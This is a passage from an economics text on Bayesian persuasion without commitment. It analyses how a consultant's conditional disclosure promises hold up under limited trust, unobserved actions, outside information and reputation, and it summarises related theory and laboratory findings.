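A conditional policy requires the principal to disclose information after the agent has done what she wanted. By then she would rather break her promise, like the prosecutor and the drug company in the earlier examples. If the owner expects the consultant to break her promise, he launches a new product in the first quarter and she earns nothing.

### Giving the principal a reason to keep her word

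In their working version, Zhao and colleagues note that the principal can partly do without commitment. The owner sees which tests she runs, so he can tell when she departs from the policy and respond by never choosing a* again. She would earn nothing from then on, so she can't gain by breaking her promise.

In the consultant's example, the owner is willing to carry out this threat because a* is never his best reply. He also loses nothing by rejecting a new offer on the old terms, because the best policy gives him no more than m(p).

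But the owner has to see the test itself, not only its result. Under the lottery, even an honest consultant says nothing in three quarters out of four. If she holds the draw in private, she can always claim that it came out against disclosure. For as long as he believed her, she would earn 1 per quarter instead of an average of 4/5. Even an honest lottery has a 10 percent chance of producing eight silent quarters in a row. Under the best policy, the owner must know the state by the fifth quarter, but she could still skip every earlier disclosure. She would then get a* for certain in the four quarters before he found her out, and earn 15/16 instead of 0.837.

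The owner can check the lottery more easily because its draw does not depend on the state. She and the owner can base it on a random number that both can see. This doesn't work for the best policy, which requires her to send news of ω1 some of the time when ω1 is true and never otherwise. The owner can't check that without knowing the state.

The threat also weakens as the policy nears its end. At the start of the second quarter, the rest of the best policy is worth 0.67 to the consultant, so she has a good reason to continue. That value falls to 0.47 by the third quarter, 0.06 by the fourth and zero by the fifth, when she earns nothing whether or not she tells the truth. If the last test costs her anything, she prefers silence. The owner foresees this and refuses the fourth request, which removes the consultant's reason to disclose anything in the fourth quarter. The same reasoning then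 undoes each earlier quarter, back to the first.

The lottery has no last quarter, so before each draw the consultant stands to lose 3/4 × 4/5 = 0.6 by walking away. She will therefore accept a small loss each time. But the draw must release the answer automatically. If she can see the outcome before deciding whether to disclose the answer, she again loses nothing by staying silent.

The agent cannot credibly threaten to refuse a* forever if he sometimes wants to choose it anyway. Suppose the present product earns the owner 0.7 and the prior is 0.2, where the lottery earns the consultant 4/5. When the first draw is due, continuing is again worth 0.6 to her. She could instead break off the lottery and run a test that raises his belief to 0.31 with probability 0.2/0.31, or about 0.65. At that belief the present product is his best reply, so he will keep it even though she broke her promise.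 The lottery therefore fails without commitment when δ is 1/2. It works if both parties have a discount factor above 0.6, because the draws then end the arrangement so rarely that continuing is worth more to her than the 2/3 she could get from a fresh disclosure.

### How much trust each policy needs

Agents rarely know for certain whether a principal will keep her word. Suppose the owner thinks she will do so with probability x, whatever the state. Full disclosure after two quarters is then acceptable to him if

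3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × (2/3 + x × 2/3) ≥ 2/3,

which requires x to be at least 3/4. With less trust than that, she can ask for only one quarter before she discloses, and her payoff drops from 3/4 to 1/2. If x is below 1/4, he won't wait even one quarter.

A single signal also requires trust, but only in one report. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender who announces how a report will be made and then, with some probability, gets to choose its message herself. The receiver can't tell whether she interfered. They define the institution's credibility as the probability that she does not interfere.

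The prosecutor can tolerate a good deal of this doubt. If she interferes in 20 percent of cases and always reports "convict" in those, she can compensate by announcing a stricter investigation, which sends "convict" for 2/7 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7. An innocent defendant then gets that message with probability 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7, as before, and the judge still convicts 60 percent of the time. She can keep this up until credibility falls to 4/7, when the official investigation never sends "convict" for an innocent defendant. Below 4/7, she can't make the investigation any stricter, and the judge acquits everyone.

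In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, the loss begins earlier. A head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and has the central bank report on the economy, which is good or bad with equal probability. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it is at least 3/4 sure that the economy is good, none if it is at least 3/4 sure that it is bad, and a small one (1) in between. With full credibility, the best report moves the firm's belief in a good economy to 3/4 or 1/4, and the average investment is 3/2. At a credibility of 2/3, the leader must commission a fully revealing report. The firm sees good news with probability 2/3, and that news makes it just sure enough to invest 2, so the average falls to 4/3. At any lower credibility, good news no longer leads to a large investment, and the leader can get an investment of at most 1.

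The firm gains from the weaker bank because the leader has to tell it more. Its expected profit is 1/4 with full credibility, the same as with no report, and 1/3 when credibility is 2/3. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such sudden drops in the sender's payoff occur at some prior and some level of credibility whenever persuasion can help her. They rarely occur very close to full credibility, so a principal who is almost fully trusted usually loses little if her credibility falls slightly.

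If the principal cannot forge evidence, a single signal may not require commitment. In Arieli and Stewart's *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2026), a sender runs tests in private and shows only the results she likes to a receiver who doesn't know how many tests she could run. Suppose a product is good or bad with equal probability, and a buyer adopts it if he is at least 3/4 sure that it is good. With commitment, the seller could get him to adopt with probability 2/3.

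Without commitment, suppose she can always run one test, and after each test has an even chance of being able to run another. She uses a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes with probability 1/5, and she shows a pass if she gets one. A pass from a single test would make the buyer 5/6 sure that the product is good, but he knows she may have tried several times. A bad product passes at least once with probability 1/3, so a pass makes him exactly 3/4 sure, and he adopts with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, as with commitment.

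Arieli and Stewart prove this in general if the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver can deter unexpected disclosures by responding in a way that is bad enough for her. Such a response always exists if she cares only about his action. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) reach a less favourable result for a sender who commits to one public test and can then run more in private. She can't get her full-commitment payoff if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more she can run and she could gain by choosing which results to disclose. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei use a stricter notion of equilibrium than Arieli and Stewart, who say their own result also holds under that notion if there is no upper limit on the number of tests.

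Unforgeable evidence helps much less with a conditional policy. The seller shows a pass because it helps her, and the buyer treats a missing pass as bad news. But when the consultant is supposed to tell the owner the truth, no result would help her, because he stops choosing a* whether he learns ω0 or ω1. She therefore has no reason to show him the evidence, even though he would know it was genuine.

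An agent who knows all this may also demand better terms. *Information Bargaining* argues that in a long relationship the receiver will probably bargain if he knows the sender's payoffs and she cannot commit to her first offer. The consultant's best policy gives the owner 2/3, which he could get without her, so he risks little by holding out for more. If he insisted on the truth after a single quarter, he would get 11/12 and she would get 1/2. Commitment therefore also protects the principal by letting her make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

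### Reputation with a series of agents

A principal who deals with many agents in turn may keep her word to one so that the next will trust her. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask when this can replace commitment for a sender who advises a series of people, each of whom acts once. They find that a patient sender can match her average payoff under commitment only if later receivers can check her past messages perfectly and the best signal assigns a single message to each state.

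The prosecutor's signal fails the second condition. Her rule is to send "convict" for 3/7 of innocent defendants, so when a convicted defendant turns out to be innocent, nobody can tell whether she followed the rule or lied. To keep her honest, later judges would have to distrust her for a while after such cases, even when she had followed the rule, and she would lose convictions as a result. In the journal version, *Persuasion for the long run*, Best and Quigley show that a less detailed record can prevent this loss. If the public sees only coarse summary statistics of her accuracy, as on many review sites, reputation can fully support the best single signal.

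Receivers may stop trusting even a committed sender over time. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025) studies a sender who fixes one signal forever. Each period, a new state is drawn and a new receiver acts on the signal's message. Receivers start out trusting the signal, but they compare it with the possibility that the messages are pure noise, sent with the same overall frequency. They switch to the noise explanation once it fits the record better by more than a set factor. Whether they ever switch depends on what receivers learn after taking the action the sender wants.

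In Ko's first example, a traffic authority puts up signs to stop drivers from speeding. The police are present with probability 0.3. The best single signal matches the prosecutor's. The authority always shows the sign when the police are there and sometimes when they are not, and drivers slow down 60 percent of the time. A driver who slows down never learns whether the police were there. One who sees no sign speeds and is never caught. This outcome has a probability of 0.4 under the announced rule and only 0.28 if the signs are unrelated to whether the police are there, so the record can only strengthen the drivers' trust. The signal stays optimal forever, however patient the authority is.

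The second example has the same probabilities, but a seller wants buyers to purchase a product that is good with probability 0.3. Buyers find out the quality after buying it. By design, half of the products with good reports are bad. A bad purchase is 1.4 times as likely if the reports are noise (0.42 compared with 0.3), so an unlucky run of bad purchases can destroy the buyers' trust. The loss is permanent because people who stop buying learn nothing that could change their minds.

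If a factor below 1.4 is enough to make buyers switch, a bad first purchase, which happens half the time, ends the relationship. The chance that trust lasts forever is then below 1/2, so the seller's long-run sales are below 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. Full disclosure would give her 0.3 in every period and never arouse suspicion, so a patient seller should tell the truth. Ko also shows that if both actions reveal the state, receivers eventually settle on the correct view, and a patient sender does best with the usual signal.

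When a consultant makes conditional promises to a succession of clients, her credibility depends on whether outsiders can see a breach. If she promised the truth on a certain date, a disappointed client can report that the date passed without disclosure. This gives her a reason to accept 3/4 from full disclosure after two quarters instead of 4/5 from a lottery whose draws nobody else can verify. If her client will refuse a* after a breach, she loses nothing by making the last disclosure, so even a slight risk to her next contract is enough to make her do it.

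### Actions the principal cannot see

Under a conditional policy, the principal must see what the agent does to know whether to reward him. A single signal works even if she can't see this. If the consultant never saw which product the owner sold, her later messages could not depend on it. He would sell whichever product was best for him each quarter given what he knew, and she would earn nothing.

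Suppose she notices each departure from a* with probability 1/2, never accuses him wrongly, and goes silent for good when she catches him. Under the lottery with α = 1/4, he would cheat, because he gains 1/6 in the current quarter and keeps his chance of the reward half the time. To stop him, she has to raise α to 3/7, which lowers her payoff from 0.8 to 0.7. He gets a rent of 1/12, since the reward must be large enough to outweigh the chance that he gets away with cheating. If she notices each departure with probability below 1/4, even promising the full truth next quarter would not stop him.

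### Information from elsewhere

The threat of silence only works if the agent can't learn the state from someone else. Suppose a trade journal reveals it to the owner with probability 1/4 before each quarter after the first, whatever he and the consultant do. Let D be his average payoff if he defies her at the start and relies on the journal. He gets 2/3 in the first quarter. After that, he either learns the state and gets 4/3 forever or is back where he began:

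D = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × (1/4 × 4/3 + 3/4 × D).

The solution is D = 0.8, compared with 2/3 when she was his only source.

The journal also helps him if he obeys, but by less. If the consultant keeps her old lottery, he gets about 0.75 from going along with it, so he launches a new product at once and she earns nothing. An early refusal from an agent who used to comply may therefore be a sign that he has found another source. To win him back, she has to raise the total chance that he learns the state before each new quarter to 9/16. The journal provides 1/4, so she must reveal the state with probability 5/12 whenever the journal doesn't. Her payoff is then

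(4/3 − 0.8) / (4/3 − 1/2) = 0.64.

| Consultant's situation | Her chance of disclosure each quarter | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sees every action, no other source | 1/4 | 0.80 |
| Notices half of his departures | 3/7 | 0.70 |
| Journal reveals the state with probability 1/4 | 5/12 | 0.64 |

As the journal becomes more likely to reveal the state, her payoff falls gradually to 1/2, then drops to zero when that chance passes 3/5. It drops because he would then rather sell a new product while waiting for the journal than give up even one quarter to learn the state for certain.

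When the judge rules every period, the same leak does less damage to the prosecutor's upfront signal. He still convicts at a belief of 1/2 until he learns the truth, and she doesn't have to change anything, but her average falls from 0.6 to 0.54. No conditional policy would do better. The judge could get 0.76 by ignoring her and waiting for the leak, so wrongful convictions can have a discounted frequency of at most 0.24. Adding the 0.3 for guilty suspects gives 0.54 again. If she used the conditional policy with δ = 1/2 without knowing about the leak, the judge would refuse her first request.

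### What people do in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested how people respond to commitment. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Like the prosecutor, the sender should always report red for a red ball and sometimes for a blue one, here half the time.

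The sender first published a reporting rule. She then learned the colour and could privately rewrite the rule. The published version applied with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the group, and both players knew this probability. Senders could report any colour in half of the groups, while in the rest they could hide the colour but not misstate it. The subjects were 384 students, who kept the same role for 25 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner in each.

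Fréchette and colleagues measured how much the senders disclosed using the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. This correlation is 0 if the reports are useless and 1 if they reveal everything.

| Chance that the published rule applies | Free to misreport: predicted | Free to misreport: observed | Can only hide: predicted | Can only hide: observed |
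|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, senders who could misreport disclosed more when their rule was binding, and those who could only hide information disclosed less. With full commitment, the two groups should have disclosed the same amount, but they were far apart. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders publish the rule they would use without any commitment.

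The results also show what happens when senders can break their promises. Among senders who could misreport and whose published rule applied 80 percent of the time, the average correlation was 0.43 for the published rules and 0.02 for the rules they privately substituted. Receivers seem to have expected this, since they responded strongly to a persuasive report when the published rule was certain to apply and hardly at all when it had a 20 percent chance of applying.

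Receivers were not perfectly rational, though. Most guessed red only above a personal threshold of confidence, and these thresholds varied. With such receivers, a sender would have earned more by disclosing more than is optimal in theory, because a report that leaves a rational receiver just indifferent fails to convince many real ones. Conditional policies carry a similar risk. The consultant's best policy leaves the owner exactly indifferent at every request, so a small misjudgement of what he wants could lose her the whole arrangement. The rent of 1/24 under full disclosure after two quarters may be worth accepting as protection against such a mistake.

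Random rematching meant that no sender could reward a receiver for an earlier guess, so the experiment tests only the single signal. It doesn't test whether people will give up money now for information later, or whether they will believe the person who promises it. Testing that would require keeping each pair together, using the same ball for many rounds, letting the sender see every guess, and hiding the receiver's earnings until the end.
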